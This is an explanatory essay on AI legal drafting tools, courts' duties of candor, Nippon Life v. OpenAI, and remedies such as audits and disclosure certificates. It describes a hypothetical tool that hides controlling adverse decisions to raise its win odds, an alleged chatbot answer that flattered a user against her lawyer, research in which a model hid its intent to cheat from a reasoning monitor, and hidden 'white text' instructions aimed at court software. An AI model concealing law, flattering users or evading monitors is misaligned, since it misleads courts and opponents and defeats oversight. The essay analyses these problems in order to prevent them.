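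Other national changes, such as cuts to legal aid or new political disputes, could still have contributed. Local behavior also matters in some places. Shah and Levy found that a group of immigration litigants had strategically chosen to file in Vermont, which helped make the state an outlier. Removing Vermont did not change their main results.

The rise in AI-like writing is also too small to explain the whole increase in self-representation, even if none of the plaintiffs behind that rise would have sued without AI. If the old rates had continued, about 21% of the recent self-represented civil rights cases and about 42% of those in the miscellaneous group would not have been self-represented. Across both groups, counting complaints on court forms, AI-like writing rose by only 9.8 percentage points. Some of the other plaintiffs may have asked a chatbot whether they had a case and then written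 the complaint themselves, which can't be detected from the text. The rest may have had reasons unrelated to AI.

Shah and Levy expect the effect to be larger in state courts, which handle most American lawsuits and have simpler rules, but they studied only federal courts. An article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) is titled *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses, but Proving It Is Another Matter*.

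## Who answers for an AI advocate's candor, and what would secure it?

Whoever signs a court filing answers for it, even if software wrote every word. That rule works fairly well for an invented case, because the signer could have looked it up. It works badly for an omission like the one in the tenant's brief. If a drafting tool found the controlling decision and dropped it because the brief scored higher without it, the lawyer who signed may not know the decision exists. A tenant who filed without a lawyer had no duty to disclose it, and the company that built the tool has never heard of the case.

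### The lawyer who signs

Under Model Rule 5.1, lawyers who manage a firm or supervise other lawyers must make reasonable efforts to see that those lawyers follow the ethics rules. Rule 5.3 gives them a similar duty over people who assist them but are not lawyers, such as paralegals and outside contractors. In Opinion 512, the ABA told managing lawyers that these rules require clear policies on generative AI and training for the people who use it.

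A supervisor is responsible for someone else's violation only if they ordered it, knowingly approved it, or learned of it in time to limit the harm and did nothing. Suppose an associate at the tenant's law firm finds the controlling decision, leaves it out and never tells the partner who signs. The partner may not have broken a rule, but the associate probably has. If software does the same thing in the associate's place, it's possible that nobody has knowingly concealed anything, because the associate was the only person who knew about the decision.

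The general duty to make reasonable efforts doesn't depend on knowledge. A disciplinary body could use it against a firm that generated forty drafts, filed the one with the best predicted odds and never asked what the others contained. But the body would first have to find out what the firm had done, and nobody has settled what counts as reasonable effort with this kind of tool.

A log of every court decision the tool retrieved would help. If the omission came to light, a judge could check whether the omitted decision was in the log, and a lawyer who had the log would struggle to deny knowing about the decision. American courts usually protect a lawyer's research from the other side, so the judge might have to inspect the log privately. But a lawyer who prefers not to know can buy a tool that keeps no log, so this remedy works only if a rule requires one.

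California is considering changes to six of its ethics rules, including those on candor and supervision. One proposed comment, according to LawNext's *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026), says a lawyer must "independently review, verify, and exercise professional judgment" about any output used for a client. Another, described in the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), would clarify that lawyers must instruct and supervise their assistants in using AI. In June 2026, the responsible committee approved a second round of public comment.

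A lawyer could check every sentence of the tenant's brief and still miss the decision, because it isn't in the output. The proposals change only the comments, not the rules, as Daily Journal's *New guidance, proposed rule changes on generative AI in legal practice* points out. A generous reader might say that professional judgment includes asking what is missing, but in California a comment is not a basis for discipline. The committee could remove the doubt by saying that a lawyer who relies on AI research must also search for controlling law that favors the other side.

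That search matters more as lawyers delegate longer tasks to AI. In August 2025, the California Supreme Court asked the State Bar to consider agentic AI, software that carries out many steps on its own, and the State Bar of California's *Agenda Item 6.3* proposed updated guidance in response. A lawyer who asks a chatbot one question at a time sees most of what it finds, but one who tells an agent to research and draft the whole motion may see only the finished document.

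### The litigant without a lawyer

*GPT, Esquire* (Pierga, 2026) notes that Opinion 512 does not apply to people who represent themselves. They still may not lie to a court, and in federal civil cases Rule 11 requires them to make a reasonable inquiry before filing. Courts have enforced these duties unevenly. A Missouri appeals court penalized one self-represented litigant $10,000 over invented cases in a frivolous appeal, and a federal court in Michigan fined another $2,900. In January 2026, a federal appeals court in Chicago declined to sanction a plaintiff it suspected of citing AI-invented cases, but reminded self-represented litigants that "Accuracy and honesty matter."

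English judges deal with this partly by trusting these filings less. The Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), an interim report from the body that advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, explains that judges can rely on a lawyer's professional duties but not on legal submissions from people without lawyers. Guidance from October 2025 suggests that judges ask litigants who seem to have used a chatbot what checks they made, and tell them they are responsible for what they file.

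This skepticism works best when judges can recognize an unreliable filing. A handwritten letter about mold and unpaid rent prompts a judge to look up the law, but a neat brief with headings and real citations may not, even though the tenant who filed it is no better able to tell what is missing than the tenant who wrote the letter.

Fines are also a poor way to prevent mistakes that the litigant cannot recognize. A worker who believed a chatbot's account of the law will be more careful in any later lawsuit, but most people rarely sue. The developer could prevent the same mistake for thousands of users, which is a good reason to ask whether it should share the responsibility.

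### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

An AI company has no law license to lose and signs no briefs. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, filed in federal court in Chicago on March 4, 2026, tests whether other areas of law can make such a company liable for what its chatbot writes.

The suit grew out of a disability insurance claim. Graciela Dela Torre sued the insurer after it stopped her benefits, then settled in January 2024 and gave up all further claims. A year later she wanted to reopen the case, but her lawyer told her the settlement ruled this out. Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026) alleges in its complaint that she gave his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and that ChatGPT answered that he was. She fired her lawyers and filed a motion to reopen the case, which Nippon says ChatGPT drafted.

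The judge refused, writing that her "second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit." The plaintiff then added Nippon to a second suit against two other companies. Nippon counts 21 motions, a subpoena, and eight notices and statements in the first case after the motion to reopen, and 44 motions and other requests in the second. One filing cited a 2013 federal decision, *Carr v. Gateway*, that does not exist. When Nippon's side asked ChatGPT about that decision, it produced the same false citation and a summary. Daily Journal's *ChatGPT on trial* puts the cost of responding to the filings at $300,000.

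Nippon makes three claims against OpenAI:

- It interfered with a contract, because Dela Torre had told ChatGPT about the settlement and ChatGPT helped her break it.
- It aided an abuse of process, meaning the use of court procedures for a purpose they were not designed for, in this case to harass Nippon.
- It practiced law in Illinois without a license.

None of these alleges that OpenAI deceived the court. The complaint uses the invented decision mainly as evidence that ChatGPT wrote the filings.

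OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the suit in May 2026. According to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*, the company argued that ChatGPT "is not a person" and uses no legal knowledge or skill. It said Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and use ChatGPT as a tool, and that the judge in her own cases should decide whether her arguments were appropriate. OpenAI also argued that ChatGPT cannot have the knowledge and intent that the interference and abuse claims require.

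Nippon replied that it was suing OpenAI, not ChatGPT. It argued that OpenAI showed its intent in how it trained the model, knew about the chats because it monitors them, and is responsible for its product like any other manufacturer. Nippon also pointed out that OpenAI had described the AI agents that hacked the company Hugging Face as "hyperfocused" on a goal, which Nippon considers inconsistent with calling ChatGPT a mere predictor of words.

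Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, accuses OpenAI of inconsistency for praising ChatGPT's help to people without lawyers while denying that ChatGPT can know or intend anything. The two positions are easier to reconcile than Kalish allows. A book of legal forms also helps people represent themselves, and it has no intentions. The better objection is that ChatGPT, unlike a book of forms, can read a lawyer's letter and tell the client that the lawyer is manipulating them.

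The case was still pending on October 9, 2026, when Kalish described the arguments on the motion to dismiss but reported no ruling. A ruling for OpenAI on the licensing claim might settle little, because Nippon sued under an older Illinois law written for unlicensed individuals rather than the 1917 law that specifically bars corporations from providing legal services.

Nippon alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep users engaged; it doesn't allege that OpenAI trained ChatGPT to win lawsuits. If Nippon is right, ChatGPT's answer about the lawyer looks more like the sycophancy that Zhang and colleagues found in simulated client interviews than like zealous advocacy. Dela Torre might have done better with a tool built only to estimate her odds, which would probably have rated the motion nearly hopeless.

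A victory for Nippon would not create a duty of candor either. If drafting a motion for someone counts as unlicensed practice, companies may respond by making their chatbots refuse personal legal questions. That would prevent some false filings but leave many tenants without help. The contract claim would not help a landlord who lost because an AI advocate hid a decision, since the landlord and tenant had no settlement to break.

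Eran Kahana, a lawyer whom Pierga quotes, would look instead at what a company built its system to do and to refuse. This approach helps with candor because nobody has to prove that the company knew about a particular case. The landlord could ask whether the developer should have built a tool that discloses controlling decisions. But American product liability law mostly covers injuries and damage to property, and a landlord who lost an eviction case has lost only money.

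England has tried making a licensed firm answerable for what its AI writes. Garfield Law uses AI to produce simple court documents. The Solicitors Regulation Authority required the firm to name accountable solicitors, and the Civil Justice Council reports that a human lawyer oversees all the documents. An opponent who receives a false claim therefore knows whom to blame. This arrangement is easier for simple claims than for the tenant's brief, where the solicitor would also need to know what the software had left out.

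A vendor's pricing could make the problem worse. A vendor that took a percentage of what its users recovered would profit from every successful omission. Rule 5.4 generally forbids lawyers from sharing legal fees with nonlawyers, which would probably prevent most such deals with law firms, but it would not stop a vendor from offering one directly to a self-represented litigant.

### When a fine is only a cost

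Suppose a business is suing for $1 million. It has a 40% chance of winning if its brief cites a damaging decision and a 55% chance if the brief leaves it out. Leaving it out raises the expected award by $150,000. If the court catches 30% of such omissions and fines each one it catches *F*, the average fine per omission is 0.3*F*. A tool that maximizes expected money will therefore leave the decision out whenever *F* is below $500,000. A fine of $10,000, the amount in the Missouri case, would cost $3,000 per omission on average.

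The 55% has to include the cases in which someone notices the omission. Suppose the business has a 64% chance of winning when nobody notices it and 34% when somebody does, because the judge then reads the decision and stops trusting the brief. Changing how often courts catch omissions changes both the gain and the fine needed to cancel it.

| Chance of getting caught | Chance of winning with the omission | Average gain from the omission | Smallest fine that cancels the gain |
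|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 62.5% | $225,000 | $4.5 million |
| 30% | 55% | $150,000 | $500,000 |
| 60% | 46% | $60,000 | $100,000 |
| 80% | 40% | $0 | None needed |

*An invented example. The chance of winning with the decision in the brief is always 40%.*

Doubling the chance of detection from 30% to 60% cuts the necessary fine by four-fifths. Few judges would impose a $500,000 fine for one missing citation, and with good reason, because an innocent oversight looks the same from the outside as a deliberate omission. Catching more omissions is probably easier than punishing each one that severely.

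A single fine would also fail in the cases where it matters most. If courts set it at $600,000 because they catch 30% of omissions overall, a tool that estimates the chance of getting caught in each case will disclose the decision to an appeals court with good clerks but omit it in a crowded trial court where that chance is 5%.

The effect of a penalty also depends on whose gains and losses the tool counts. A lawyer who takes a third of the recovery gains only $50,000 on average from the omission, so with a 30% chance of getting caught, a fine of about $167,000 on the lawyer would cancel the gain. The lawyer may also fear losing a license or facing the same judge next month. A tool that maximizes the client's recovery doesn't account for these consequences to the lawyer unless its designers include them.

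### Forbidding the omission

A designer can instead have the tool discard any draft that omits a controlling adverse decision, then pick the strongest of the rest. No one then has to estimate the risk that an omission will be caught. In the example, the tool will file the brief with a 40% chance of winning, however much the business could gain from the omission.

If the condition covers only decisions that the tool has found, training will reward the tool for finding fewer of them. A model that looks up a few helpful cases and stops will never have anything to disclose. Designers should therefore give the search for adverse law to a separate program that is not rewarded when the client wins.

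That program will make mistakes, and generating many drafts can give it more chances to do so. Suppose 20 of the 40 drafts leave out the decision, and the program catches each omission 90% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A draft it misses will probably have the highest score, so the check would still fail most of the time.

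An easy improvement is for the tool to require the decision in all forty drafts once the program flags it in one. The omission would then get through only if the program missed it 20 times in a row, which is almost impossible if its mistakes are independent. In practice they won't be, because a program that wrongly treats the decision as limited to office leases will make that mistake about every draft, and a lawyer will have to catch it.

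It is unclear how accurate such a program would be on real briefs. Tippett and colleagues did not test the similar tool they proposed for judges, and the errors reported in *Commit or Abstain?* suggest that a weak model would miss some adverse decisions and raise false alarms about others. False alarms are a fairly minor problem, since a lawyer can read a short list of cases and reject the irrelevant ones, but a missed decision leaves the lawyer wrongly confident that nothing is missing.

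Designers also need to be careful about what they penalize. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), OpenAI researchers found that penalizing a model for writing in its reasoning that it intended to cheat could teach it to hide that intention and keep cheating. A legal model penalized for writing "leave this case out" in its reasoning might stop writing it but still leave the case out.

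### Rewards, reviewers and audits

A developer could avoid much of this by rewarding something other than winning. Kenton and colleagues got their most accurate mathematics model by training on the true answers, and Lee and colleagues improved predictions of court orders by also rewarding the reasoning. Both groups had correct answers to work from, but nobody has one for the bakery's lawsuit, so a developer cannot reward a brief for being right overall.

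Candor is easier to score than correctness because nobody has to decide who should have won. A developer can write practice cases that each contain one controlling decision against the client, and give no credit to a brief that fails to cite it. The score would also need to cover how the brief describes the decision, or the model might learn to cite it in a footnote and misdescribe it. Kim's experiment suggests a reward of this kind but did not test one.

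A second model can also review the draft before a lawyer sees it. Independent review has the best experimental support of these remedies, although the experiments used mathematics, programming and logic problems. When debate helped in Elasky and colleagues' tests, a single critique provided nearly all the benefit. This suggests that a law firm could get one good review from a model that searches a different legal database, then have a lawyer read the cases it flags. A lawyer who only skims the draft is a weaker safeguard, like Wen and colleagues' hurried evaluators.

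An auditor who reads the reward formula can catch some problems before anyone uses the tool, such as Badhe's rewards for burdening an opponent or Sahoo and Shenk's for citations and length. But in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the model learned to fool the judge under a baseline reward that looked harmless.

Audits should therefore test behavior too. The auditor could give the tool a case with a controlling adverse decision, confirm from the log that the tool found it, and then check whether the brief discloses it. Some tests should involve a weak opponent, because that is when hiding a decision is most likely to succeed.

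The Californian and English proposals deal with lawyers, witnesses and experts rather than developers, so for now customers would have to press for audits. A large law firm can refuse to buy a tool unless the vendor explains what it trained the tool to maximize, but a tenant using a free chatbot has no such bargaining power.

### Telling the court about AI

Some courts make filers disclose their use of AI. A local rule in the Northern District of Texas requires a notice on the first page of any brief prepared with generative AI. José Arteaga, a federal magistrate judge in Pennsylvania, also requires filers, including those without lawyers, to identify the tool, how they used it and which passages it generated, and to certify that every citation is accurate. In New South Wales, Australia, anyone who uses AI to prepare written submissions must verify that every authority exists, is accurate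 and is relevant.

These certificates target invented and misdescribed cases. The tenant's lawyer could truthfully sign all of them, because every case in the brief is real and accurately described.

In its October 2026 final report, the Civil Justice Council rejected a general duty on English lawyers to declare that they used AI or to name the tool, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*. The council had said in its interim report that AI was becoming hard to separate from ordinary legal software, and that declarations could raise more questions and add to delays. It preferred to ensure that a named lawyer takes responsibility for each document. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, has called for new rules on transparency, in remarks quoted by New Law Journal. The council seems mostly right about candor, because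 a judge will learn very little from a notice of AI use once nearly every brief involves some AI.

The council is stricter about evidence. To keep the evidence in witnesses' own words, it proposes requiring them to declare that AI did not generate or influence the substance of their statements, as Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026) reports. A tenant whose tool had tried twenty versions of her story on a simulated judge could not honestly sign that declaration. Experts could use AI but would have to explain how they used it in enough detail for the other side to test their evidence.

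A more useful certificate for lawyers would say that someone had searched for controlling decisions against the client, using a tool that did not write the brief, and had disclosed any they found. A lawyer who signed it without a search would be making a false statement to the court. A search would probably reveal any such decision to the lawyer, who could then no longer claim ignorance. English barristers already owe the court a similar duty.

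### Would stricter duties hurt people without lawyers?

A tenant who uses a chatbot because she can't afford a lawyer may have the most to lose from these rules. The English guidance for judges acknowledges that a chatbot may be the only help some litigants get, and the Civil Justice Council thinks discouraging its use would be undesirable. The council's proposals don't cover these litigants, but it asked for urgent work on guidance for them. Sir Colin Birss, who chaired its working group, has separately suggested a strict page limit for the documents in which they set out their cases. That would spare judges some AI-generated padding, but a tenant who had to shorten her brief might first cut the paragraph about the decision against her.

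Disclosing the decision lowers the tenant's predicted chance of winning from 61% to 48%. But a tenant with a lawyer already faces the same drop, because the lawyer has to disclose the decision. If AI advocates had to disclose it too, the tenant without a lawyer would lose an advantage that people who can afford lawyers never had.

If the duty falls on her and the court fines her for what the chatbot left out, she may stop using it. If the duty falls on the developer, whose tool must then cite the decision and draft the best answer to it, she has nothing extra to do and gets a stronger argument than she could write herself. But the developer would have to keep its legal sources current, and might charge for that or stop offering legal help. A milder rule would require the tool only to tell her about the decision and how to answer it, and let her decide whether to cite it.

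Stricter duties would also protect people like the homeowner suing her insurer. She can't find what the insurer's tool left out, so a rule that forces the insurer to disclose more would help her more than it would help a company with its own legal team.

Better tools for weaker parties could serve some of the same purpose. According to Pierga, Alaska's courts worked with the company LawDroid on a chatbot for people without lawyers, and the federal court in northern New York has a virtual assistant that guides users through its procedures. A court could go further and publish the leading decisions on both sides of common disputes such as evictions, so that the tenant, the landlord and the judge all start from the same list. In the $1 million example, omissions stop being profitable once courts and opponents catch 80% of them. Such tools would cost money that many courts don't have, and courts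 that use AI to read briefs would also have to guard against manipulation, such as the "white text" described by the Civil Justice Council, which contains instructions that software can read but people can't see.

More persuasive help is not always good for the person who gets it. *Family law AI tools “could make conflict worse”* (Hilborne, 2026) reports a warning that litigants' AI tools could undermine efforts to calm family disputes. A father who wins a custody hearing by using an AI tool to attack the mother still has to arrange birthdays and school holidays with her.

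We don't know how much stricter duties would hurt poorer litigants, partly because few people have measured what these litigants gain from AI now. Jones (2026), in *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"*, describes a review that found the justice system measures whether AI makes it more efficient, but not whether AI helps people with their legal problems. A housing court could test the effect by giving half of the tenants who ask for help a tool that discloses adverse decisions to the court, and giving the other half a tool that only warns them privately. It could then compare how many tenants in each group keep their homes and how often judges miss controlling law.
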